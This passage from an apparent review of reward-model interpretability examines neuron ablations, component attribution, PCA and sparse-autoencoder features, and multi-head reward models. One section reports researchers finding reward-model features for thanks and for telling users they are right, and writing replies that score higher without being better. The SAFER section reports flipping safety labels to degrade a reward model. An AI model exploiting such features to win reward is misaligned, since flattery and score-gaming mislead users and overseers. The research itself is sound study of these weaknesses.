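Mixing the goals did lower the models' confidence in both studies. Even when Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models ordered a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than the specialists' scores. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained on both goals were slightly underconfident, meaning the difference between two scores understated how often people would prefer the higher-scoring reply.

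### Removing neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova studied the models' individual neurons, which are the units in the feed-forward part of each layer. They averaged each neuron's activation over the data for a goal and selected the most active 10%. They then removed these neurons by setting their activations to zero.

Removing the selected neurons from the harmless specialists lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Removing them from the helpful specialists lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons promote one goal and often suppress the other.

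The increases may simply mean that removing the neurons made the specialists' choices more random. Each specialist scores far below 50% on many tasks for the other goal, so more random choices would raise its accuracy there. In the harmless specialists, removal moved accuracy toward 50% on both kinds of XSTest requests, from 98.7% to 71.2% on the harmful ones and from 5.8% to 32.8% on the innocent ones. In SmolLM2-1.7B, removal reduced each specialist to between 50% and 52% on the kind of comparisons it had learned from. We would expect this if the neurons were needed for scoring in general.

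The results also depend on the method of removal. Tanwar and Atanasova tried replacing each activation with its average, which removes information about the particular reply but keeps the neuron at its usual level. The mixed SmolLM2-1.7B model then still ordered 72% of comparisons correctly, compared with 48% when they replaced activations with zeros. But the mixed SmolLM2-360M model fell to 7%, reversing most of its choices. They used zeros in the main experiments because the results varied less.

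### Neurons shared by both goals

The neurons selected for the two goals overlapped by about 50% (the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one). When Tanwar and Atanasova instead picked neurons at random, taking the same proportion from each layer as in the selected sets, the overlap was 30%. Random sets spread evenly over the network would overlap by about 5%. Most of the difference between 5% and 30% arises because both selected sets are concentrated in the later layers.

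The remaining overlap could reflect considerations that the two goals share, but it could also arise because both specialists began as the same language model, and some neurons may be highly active on almost any conversation. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that mostly the same neurons were active for preferred and rejected replies, so a high average activation doesn't show that a neuron helps distinguish good replies from bad ones. A useful further control would be to measure how much each specialist's most active neurons overlap with those of the original language model.

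Next, they divided the neurons into those selected for both goals and those selected for only one, and removed each group from the mixed models. The figures below are changes in percentage points, and the averages are measured from baselines of 61.0% on harmlessness tasks and 50.5% on helpfulness tasks.

| Neurons removed | All harmlessness tasks | All helpfulness tasks | XSTest, harmful requests | XSTest, innocent requests |
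|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 | −25.5 | −5.8 |
| Harmless only | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.0 | +6.2 |
| Helpful only | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

Removing the shared neurons did by far the most damage, and it affected both goals. This is evidence that the goals can't be adjusted separately, at least through these neurons. But the groups may differ in size. If each set contains 10% of all neurons and the overlap is 50%, the shared group is twice as large as either of the others. The paper reports that the shared neurons are less than 5% of the total, which would mean a smaller overlap. Tanwar and Atanasova also did not compare the result with removing the same number of random neurons from the mixed models, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the neurons' role in both goals and how much from switching off many very active neurons.

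Results on individual tasks also suggest partial separation, which the averages obscure. Removing the harmless-only neurons made the mixed models somewhat worse at preferring refusals to harmful requests, but better at preferring answers to innocent ones. On a similar task from another benchmark, accuracy on innocent requests rose by 9.7 points. Accuracy on helpfulness tasks hardly changed. These neurons therefore seem to influence caution without much effect on other judgments, so adjusting them is roughly what a developer with an overcautious assistant would want. However, the effect is small, and removing the neurons doesn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones.

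Sharing neurons does not necessarily cause interference. Among the mixed models, SmolLM2-1.7B came closest to the specialists' accuracy, but removing its most active neurons also reduced accuracy the most, by 27.6 points on harmlessness tasks and 13.6 on helpfulness tasks. So a model can depend heavily on one group of neurons for both goals and still judge both almost as well as the specialists.

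### Copying activity from the specialists

Shared neurons might carry information useful for both goals, such as whether a reply makes sense, or the two specialists might use them in conflicting ways. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with activation patching. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the helpful specialist into the mixed model, did the same with the harmless specialist, and recorded how accuracy changed each time. A task scored +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

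| Neurons copied | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, for comparison with shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Selected for one goal only | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, for comparison with one goal only | 0.00 | +0.02 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons' activity usually had opposite effects depending on which specialist it came from. The average score was negative on seven of the eight tasks and zero on the other. Helpfulness tasks showed no clear pattern, with a negative score on eight, a positive score on seven and a score of zero on two. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons encode incompatible representations, but their evidence comes almost entirely from the harmlessness tasks.

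Most of those tasks depend on whether the reply refuses, and the specialists have opposite preferences about refusal. Activity copied from them could therefore have opposite effects even if the shared neurons carried only a single signal for or against refusing, with no second consideration competing for those neurons. The scores also don't reflect the size of each change, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

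The test shows how the specialists' activity affects the mixed model, but the mixed model may never produce such activity itself. Its training may have resolved the conflict, for example by making the signal depend on whether the request is harmful. Researchers could check this by copying the mixed model's own activity between pairs that differ in helpfulness and pairs that differ in harmlessness.

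### Shared components in larger reward models

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines two larger public reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has one reward head. ArmoRM has 19 heads and combines their outputs into an overall score.

Nadaf used a method called component attribution. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part. Both add their output to a running total that becomes the final representation h. Because the head takes a weighted sum of h, the score also splits into a sum:

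r = w·e + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·a₃₂ + w·m₃₂) + b

Here e is the initial representation of the last token, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the 32 layers. A component's attribution is its term in this sum. Nadaf treats a final rescaling step as part of w.

Nadaf used pairs from RewardBench to find the ten components with the largest attributions for each of four qualities: helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. In Skywork, the lists for any two qualities shared nine or ten components (an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00). In ArmoRM, they shared six to eight (0.43 to 0.67). Two random lists of ten would share only one or two.

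Nadaf interprets this as a difference between a single-score model, which uses the same components for every quality, and a multi-attribute model, which uses more specialised ones. The comparison has only one model of each type, and the two differ in training data and base model. Nadaf's tool averaged ArmoRM's 19 heads by default, but ArmoRM weights them according to the prompt. The attributions therefore describe a slightly different score from the one ArmoRM gives.

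Sharing a component is also weaker evidence of entanglement than sharing a neuron, because each feed-forward component contains thousands of neurons, and different groups of them could handle helpfulness and safety. The last feed-forward component was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness in both models. It may rank this high only because it is the last step before the head.

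Nadaf also compared contrasting replies to find directions in the representation that correspond to particular concepts. Adding any of six such directions to Skywork's representation raised the score linearly. Any direction v would change the score linearly, because adding αv to the final representation changes the score by exactly α(w·v), where w is the head's weight vector. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the model represents the concepts linearly, though Nadaf treats it as such. The published figures fit this explanation, since the slope for all six concepts is about 2.9 times the alignment between the concept and the head.

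Two of the six concepts, confidence and hedging, ought to be opposites, but adding the direction for either one raised Skywork's score by a similar amount (slopes of 0.77 and 0.71). If the directions captured only those qualities, we would expect one to raise the score and the other to lower it. Both probably contain something more general, such as the difference between a good reply and a bad one.

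### Attribution and causal effect

A component can have a large attribution even if the score's preference does not depend on it. Suppose a component adds 5 points to both the preferred reply and the rejected one. Its attribution is large for both, but replacing its output for one reply with its output for the other does not change the score. Another component might add almost nothing to the score directly but supply information that every later layer uses. Its attribution would be close to zero, but changing its output could change the score a lot.

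To test whether components with larger attributions have larger causal effects, Nadaf copied each component's activity from the rejected reply into the preferred one and measured the change in score. The table gives the rank correlation between attribution and effect across all 64 components, for one pair of replies per quality.

| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
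| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

None of the correlations is strongly positive. For helpfulness, only two differ significantly from zero, and both are negative. Skywork's correlation for correctness is also negative. For Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward components had the largest attributions, with 5.6 points for the last one. The largest causal effects were in the first two layers, with 30.3 points for the first feed-forward component. The late components had almost no causal effect.

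Nadaf's explanation is that the network has redundant paths, so other components compensate when a late one changes. This can't explain the result for the last feed-forward component, because no later layer can compensate for it. That component may have contributed similarly to both replies' scores, as in the example of 5 points each. The early layers have large effects partly because they process the words, so replacing their output changes the input to every later layer. Scoring would therefore depend on the early layers even if the model judged helpfulness elsewhere.

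The experiment covered only six pairs, partly because testing every component took about half an hour per pair. Even so, the result weakens the comparison between Skywork and ArmoRM, which relied entirely on attribution. The overlap figures show which components add most to the score when the replies differ in a given quality. To show that Skywork has no separate mechanisms for safety and helpfulness, researchers would have to change components and find that they could not change one quality's effect without also changing the other's.

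## Can the considerations be extracted without labelling them?

Probes, regressions and ablations require someone to name a quality first. Researchers can instead let an algorithm divide the reward model's representation into parts, then work out what each part means. The two main methods so far are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, and sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find features in human preference data.

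### Decomposed Reward Models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, tried to recover several considerations from ordinary comparisons. They build what they call a Decomposed Reward Model in four steps:

1. Run a fixed network on about 550,000 comparisons and record its representation of each reply.
2. Subtract the rejected reply's representation from the chosen one's: z = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻).
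3. Apply PCA to these differences. It gives a list of directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the differences vary along each.
4. Treat each direction v as a reward head that gives a reply the score v·h(x, y).

PCA doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so Luo and colleagues used 50 directions and their negatives, making 100 heads. The fixed networks were two existing reward models, built on Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B. For comparison, the researchers trained a single ordinary head on the same data.

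They then tested every head on comparisons grouped by attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour, and reported the best head for each. On the Gemma model, the best head for user-friendliness was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the single head. For humour, the figures were 96.4% and 69.0%. Most gains on the Llama model were smaller.

### How much comes from picking the best head?

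These figures are partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose each head using the same items that they used to report its accuracy. The groups were small. Luo and colleagues say that each had over 80 items, and the published accuracies fit sizes of 80 to 104. On 80 items, the accuracy of a head that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent guessing heads would score about 64% on average. (Using 50 heads and their negatives gives nearly the same figure.)

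The best heads all beat 64%, so they contain information about the attributes. To test whether they improve on the single head, we can compare them with the highest accuracy we would expect among 100 independent heads if each one's true accuracy were the same as the single head's. The "selection" columns give this expected maximum.

| Attribute | Gemma, single | Gemma, best | Gemma, selection | Llama, single | Llama, best | Llama, selection |
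|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.64 | 0.719 | 0.899 | 0.83 |
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.81 | 0.893 | 0.952 | 0.97 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.79 | 0.838 | 0.912 | 0.93 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.91 | 0.875 | 0.981 | 0.95 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.96 | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.99 |

On the Gemma model, the results for user-friendliness and humour are about 15 points higher than selection alone would produce, so a large part of those gains is probably real. The result for user-friendliness on the Llama model is also clearly above this benchmark. In five of the ten cases, the best head does no better than selection alone could explain. Gains in those cases could still be real, because the benchmark is demanding when many of the 100 heads are probably worse than the trained one. Choosing each head on half of the items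 and testing it on the other half would show whether the gains are real.

Even where the gains are real, some attributes share a head. On the Gemma model, one head was best for humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, and another was best for both storytelling and linguistic creativity. A head that responded to an informal tone, for example, might do well on both humour and user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads by hand to find out what they responded to.

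They also combined the heads to suit a particular attribute, using five labelled comparisons to give each head a weight that fell exponentially with its average loss. This raised average accuracy on the Gemma model from 71.4% for the single head to 90.0%. Combining 100 random directions in the same way gave 84.8%, so most of the improvement on Gemma came from having many heads and a few labels for the attribute, rather than from PCA. On the Llama model, average accuracy was 84.4% for the single head, 87.5% for the better set of random heads and 93.1% for the PCA heads.

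### Why the directions need not be considerations

The PCA step makes almost no use of people's choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in every pair would change each difference z to −z, but PCA would return the same directions. These directions describe how replies differ, regardless of which differences people care about.

Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that preference learning and PCA are nevertheless related. They assume that the differences average zero, approximate the training objective for small scores, and conclude that the best weights w satisfy

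cΣw = 2λw

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, λ is a penalty on large weights, and c is a constant from the approximation. Any nonzero w that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of Σ, which is what PCA computes. But c is negative, because 1 − σ(u) is approximately 1/2 − u/4. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. This makes sense because the derivation begins by removing the average difference between chosen and rejected replies, which is the main evidence of what people prefer.

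The PCA heads probably work as well as they do because the networks were already reward models. Training on comparisons would have made replies differ along directions that matter to the score. With the Gemma model, the direction of greatest variance was right 73.5% of the time on RewardBench, and the trained head was right 73.3% of the time. PCA can also find useful directions in an ordinary chat model. With Gemma-2-9B, weighted PCA heads averaged 79.6% on the five attributes, compared with 74.6% for a trained head and 63.0% for random heads.

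Useful directions may still mix considerations. Suppose that replies differ only in helpfulness and correctness, that both differences have a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.943, the figure for the two ratings in *HelpSteer2*. PCA returns these two directions:

(helpfulness + correctness) / √2, with variance 1.943

(helpfulness − correctness) / √2, with variance 0.057

PCA settles the rotation problem that Drago and colleagues identified, but only by convention. It requires directions to be at right angles and orders them by variance. Considerations that usually occur together, such as helpfulness and correctness, have no reason to be at right angles. PCA therefore finds one direction that is roughly overall quality and another that is how much more helpful than correct a reply is, and neither matches helpfulness or correctness. Ordering by variance may also rank a rare but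 serious fault low, because it accounts for little of the variation between replies.

### Splitting a score into features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the representation h into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which reconstructs h from them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + c

Each d is a direction that the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and c is a constant vector. M is usually several times the length of h, but training forces nearly all of the activations to be zero for any one input. As Nadaf points out, a reward head that takes a weighted sum of h also takes a weighted sum of the features:

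r ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + constant

Each unit of feature i adds w·dᵢ points to the score. Suppose w·d is 0.8 for a refusal feature and −0.3 for an apology feature. A reply that activates refusal at 3 and apology at 2 then gains 2.4 points from refusal and loses 0.6 from apology. The formula applies directly only to the representation that the head receives. To see the effect of a feature in an earlier layer, researchers have to change its activation and run the rest of the network.

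Requiring few active features limits the rotation problem. If one reply activates only refusal and another only apology, rotating the two directions by 45 degrees would make each reply activate both features, and training would penalise the extra activity. However, this penalty favours whichever dictionary can describe the representation with the fewest active features. If correct replies are nearly always helpful, it favours one feature for "correct and helpful" over two separate ones.

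### Phrases that change the score

An early study of this kind, published on the Alignment Forum in July 2024, examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. They selected the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gaps between the two responses' scores and estimated every feature's effect on the score. They then tested the 300 most promising features by switching them off one at a time.

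Many of the features they described responded to specific phrases. Some lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text or the words "I don't know". In one pair of replies, switching off the "I don't know" feature raised the preferred reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02 and left the other's unchanged. Other features raised the score for thanks or for telling users they were right. The researchers used these features to write replies that scored higher without being better. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France increased its score.

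Switching off the features usually removed only part of the effect, and features for famous names and films could not be exploited in this way. The study also used a weak reward model and only the pairs with the most extreme differences. But the features match patterns in the training data. A reader counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected reply contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred reply did. A penalty for web addresses would therefore predict most of these choices, even though people may have objected to something else, such as made-up links.

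### A reward model made of features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made the features part of the reward model itself. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 language model, using about 50 million text sequences from the web. They recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, where they expected more abstract meanings. They then removed the later layers, attached a reward head to the features, and trained the head and the earlier layers on about 80,000 comparisons. In the resulting model, SARM, the score is exactly the sum of each feature's activation times its weight.

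The largest version scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4. The learned features help, but most of the accuracy doesn't depend on them. The encoder also stayed fixed while the layers before it changed, so a feature could respond to different text than it did when the autoencoder learned it.

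To test whether they could adjust one consideration separately, the researchers selected the feature most closely associated with preferred replies in a safety dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for preferred replies to safety prompts in *RewardBench 2* increased, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. This is close to the separate adjustment a developer would want. Part of the selectivity is guaranteed, because changing a feature's weight cannot affect replies in which the feature is inactive. The other scores also combined rejected replies to safety prompts with replies to every other kind of prompt, so an increase for the rejected safety replies could have been hard to see.

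### Using features to change the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the comparisons that teach a reward model about safety. They trained two small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons from safety datasets. For each of an autoencoder's 16,384 features, they calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the feature's total activity in preferred and rejected replies, and C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the highest-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. They ranked the comparisons by how strongly these features distinguished the two replies, reversed the labels of those at the top, and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after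 they reversed 5% of the labels.

| How they chose the pairs | 1B, safety | 1B, chat | 3B, safety | 3B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the difference in reward score | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by features lowered safety accuracy the most and didn't lower chat accuracy. Reversing 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the 1B model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. Reversing pairs chosen by GPT-4o-mini's ratings had little effect on safety, so the features contained information that this simpler method missed. This is good evidence that researchers can find and change the training signal for safety without harming general chat ability. But the experiment used the 32 safety features as a single group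 and doesn't show that they are separate considerations.

Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest feature scores improved safety accuracy by 1.9 points in the 1B model and 1.6 in the 3B model. These gains are less certain, because reversing 0.5% of the labels at random also raised the 1B model's safety accuracy by 0.9 points.

### Are the features better than random directions?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, tested whether a small reward model built on features works well. They used existing autoencoders for ordinary chat models and compared how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected replies. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred replies and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones, measured the representation along those 256 directions, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score. They did this separately for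 two safety datasets and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The next table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma-2-9B from different inputs.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Full representation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

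The selected directions beat random ones by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. With about 1,000 test items, a difference of 1.4 points could easily be chance. The full representation did as well as the selected directions or slightly better. A few hundred random directions retain much of the information in a representation, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected directions are the considerations behind people's choices.

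The selected directions did have an advantage when Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for an assistant. The assistant's accuracy on SafeRLHF was 79.9%, compared with 78.7% with the full representation, and the differences on the other tests were similarly small. Liu and colleagues suggest that the selected directions respond less to differences between human-labelled data and the assistant's own replies.

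*SparseRM* still relies on labels for the considerations, since each dataset already isolates safety or truthfulness. *SAFER* also starts from safety datasets, and it uses GPT-4o to select the relevant features.

### Topic or judgment?

SARM's features come without names, so Zhang and colleagues collected the text that activated each one and asked GPT-4o to describe the pattern and rate its consistency. Feature 60427, which has a positive weight, was named "ethical considerations". Its published examples include advice never to request sensitive information by email, a suggestion to discuss equality and respect, and an invitation to "feel free to ask" further questions. The last example has nothing to do with ethics, so the feature might respond to a courteous tone or to the way assistants end their replies.

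Names can also overlap. One sentence about reusable computer code is an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training an autoencoder doesn't guarantee features that match human concepts.

Even an accurate name may describe a topic rather than a judgment. A feature that tracked ethical quality would be more active for a good discussion of privacy than for a bad one, while a topic feature would be equally active for both. With a positive weight, the topic feature would raise the score of any reply that mentioned privacy. As with probes, comparing good and bad replies on the same topic would help to distinguish the two. The three examples for feature 60427 include no unethical advice, so they fit either interpretation.

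*SAFER* has the same ambiguity. Shi and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o to rate 500 random features for relevance to safety, and the two sets of ratings matched more than 80% of the time. But the instructions were to give the top rating to both unsafe content and refusals, so the agreement shows that people and GPT-4o recognise the same topics, not that a feature separates safe replies from unsafe ones. The top-ranked feature, number 1472, was more active in preferred replies, yet GPT-4o described it as detecting content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Another feature, which both GPT-4o and human annotators associated with avoiding harm, was more active in rejected replies. Names based on the text alone would mislead readers about whether these features are more active in preferred or rejected replies. The researchers' ranking of comparisons avoided this problem because it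 used the sign of s.

*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter way to check a feature's name, in which GPT-4 uses the feature's description to predict how active it will be on each token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activity. Movva and colleagues similarly kept only descriptions that matched a feature's behaviour on new pairs. Such checks would still not show whether a feature tracks a topic or a judgment about it unless the new text included both good and bad treatments of the topic.

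Features may also reflect simpler differences between good and bad text. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity for 1,000 pieces of reasoning with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards. The features that best distinguished the two groups formed clear clusters, with a separation score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features.

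The researchers had selected those features because they separated the groups, so some separation was inevitable. Of the high-reward answers, 99% ended with a boxed result, compared with 69% of the others. Length, a boxed result and a properly closed reasoning section alone distinguished the groups with an average AUC of 0.70, though this varied considerably between tests. A general autoencoder trained on ordinary text found almost no separation (0.012). Nagilla and colleagues conclude that their features mostly detect whether an answer is complete. These rewards didn't come from human comparisons, but the same problem could affect any method that selects features by comparing preferred and rejected replies.

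### Do the same features appear again?

If considerations are present in a network, we would expect different autoencoders to find them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how agreement between autoencoders depends on the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a match as strict if the feature's encoder and decoder directions were both closest to those of the same counterpart, with both similarities above 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

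For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For another type, the share rose from 28% to 47%. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the same. Weaker matches could have unrelated descriptions. For example, one feature described as medical vocabulary had a counterpart described as mathematical expressions and code.

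More data alone may not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders learned substantially different features when trained on the same data from different random starting points. Other studies they cite found that each run's features together covered similar parts of the representation, and that the features that varied between runs fell within groups of directions that recurred. This resembles the rotation problem, because the same region recurs but has no unique set of axes.

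Some evidence suggests that safety features group together in different models. Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders on four models, including one of their reward models, and mapped the learned feature directions in two dimensions. Safety features formed a cluster in every model, with features for safe and unsafe content in separate parts of it. Shi and colleagues did not match individual features between the models, so a feature for refusing illegal requests in one might correspond to several features, or none, in another.

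## Does training on separate ratings produce separate scores?

Developers who want separate scores can ask people to rate each attribute separately, so that each score corresponds to a named attribute from the start. Some designs use a different network for each attribute, while others share one network except for its last layer. All of them eventually combine the scores, because training an assistant requires a single reward.

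### Two models and a constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used two networks. Crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

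A reward model R learned from the helpfulness rankings with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A second network, the cost model C, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks:

L = −log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

Here C₁ is the cost of the more harmful reply and C₂ the cost of the other, and s is +1 for an unsafe reply and −1 for a safe one. The first term ranks the two replies. The other two terms make zero the boundary between unsafe replies, which belong above it, and safe ones, which belong below.

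Training then seeks the highest reward that keeps the assistant's average cost, plus a margin d, at or below zero. It does this by maximising R − λC, raising λ when the average cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is low enough. Because the constraint applies only to the average, three replies with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +2.

Raters agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53%) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones.

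This advantage may depend on the prompts. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected overall preferences for the mostly ordinary requests in *HelpSteer2*. They kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement. Agreement then reached 0.843 on the chance-corrected scale used for *HelpSteer2*, compared with 0.791 for helpfulness ratings after similar filtering. Many prompts in *Safe RLHF* set helpfulness against safety, so raters giving one overall answer had to weigh the two against each other. This conflict probably arose less often in *HelpSteer2*.

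Dai and colleagues applied their method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. The share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. But each round added new prompts and ratings, so separation does not account for all of the improvement. In a closer comparison, the researchers collected overall preferences for the first round's replies and trained on them with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with their own method. Both the ratings and the training method differed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

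They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable λ. At any given moment, the adjustable version also maximises a weighted sum, so its advantage probably comes from finding a suitable weight and changing it during training.

### One network with several heads

A cheaper design attaches several heads to one network. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues gave each of the five attributes its own head, which takes a weighted sum of the same representation:

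r_k(x, y) = w_k·h(x, y) + b_k

Training minimises the squared difference between each r_k and the human rating for that attribute. Ratings on a fixed scale determine the scores themselves, which comparisons do not. Adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley–Terry score leaves every comparison between replies to that prompt unchanged, so a score of 4 on one prompt need not mean a better reply than a score of 2 on another.

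The heads still leave open how much each attribute should count. To train assistants, the researchers used

total = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights because they best distinguished the better reply from the worse one on RewardBench prompts, so the weights may not reflect how the raters made trade-offs. How the weight is divided between helpfulness and correctness also matters little. The two human ratings correlate at 0.943, so the sum of the first two terms would correlate at 0.98 with helpfulness alone.

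Separate heads did not make the overall judgment more accurate in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. The raters may have treated helpfulness as close to overall quality, because the difference in helpfulness between two replies correlated at 0.90 with how strongly people preferred one of them.

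### A gate that depends on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a system that answers both chemistry questions and requests for jokes. ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, lets the weights vary. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and gives each of 19 heads a weight. The weights cannot be negative and add up to 1:

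score = Σ g_k(x) × r′_k(x, y), where r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbosity

The second formula corrects for length. Most heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each head's score to remove the correlation on UltraFeedback. The corrected "honesty" score no longer directly predicts an honesty rating, because a longer reply loses points even if it is just as honest.

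ArmoRM has 19 separate heads, but they all use the same underlying network. That network came from an ordinary reward model trained on overall preferences, and the researchers froze it before fitting the heads by linear regression. The heads are therefore probes, and training on the separate ratings did not change the representation they read.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its network. The gain was largest on difficult chat comparisons and on reasoning. The paper does not show how much of the gain came from the heads, the gate or the length correction.

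The gate can undo the separation because it learns from overall preferences. Its training data includes HH-RLHF, so it could learn to recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. Bai and colleagues suspected that reward models trained on pooled data do something similar.

Even if the heads recover the separate ratings perfectly, the gate can weight safety so lightly that it barely affects the result. In the earlier example, reply A is rated 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and reply B is rated 1 and 2. With weights of 1/3 for helpfulness and 2/3 for safety, both replies score 1.67. But if a dangerous request looks innocent and the gate assigns weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A scores 2.8 and B scores 1.1.

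The gate's weights are also hard to interpret, because when attributes are strongly correlated, different ways of dividing weight between them can fit overall preferences about equally well. Wang, Xiong and colleagues hoped a decomposable score would show people, for example, that 60% of a high score came from length, but such percentages can be largely arbitrary when the heads are correlated.

*ENCORE* (2025) replaces the learned gate with a fixed rule that gives less weight to attributes whose ratings have high entropy, meaning they are spread widely over the scale. The rule is easier to inspect, but the spread of an attribute's ratings doesn't measure how much the attribute matters.

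### A layer of named concepts

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, make the final score depend entirely on ten named concepts, including correctness, honesty, safety and readability. Their model, CB-RM, multiplies each concept score by a weight that depends on the prompt, and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w(x)·c(x, y)

This resembles ArmoRM's formula, but CB-RM learns the concepts and the overall choice at the same time. It also represents each concept score as a range of likely values, which helps decide which labels to collect.

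Labelling ten concepts for every pair is expensive, so the method picks the labels that should teach it most. For a given pair and concept, it considers several plausible versions of the model and calculates

gain = entropy of their average prediction − average entropy of their predictions

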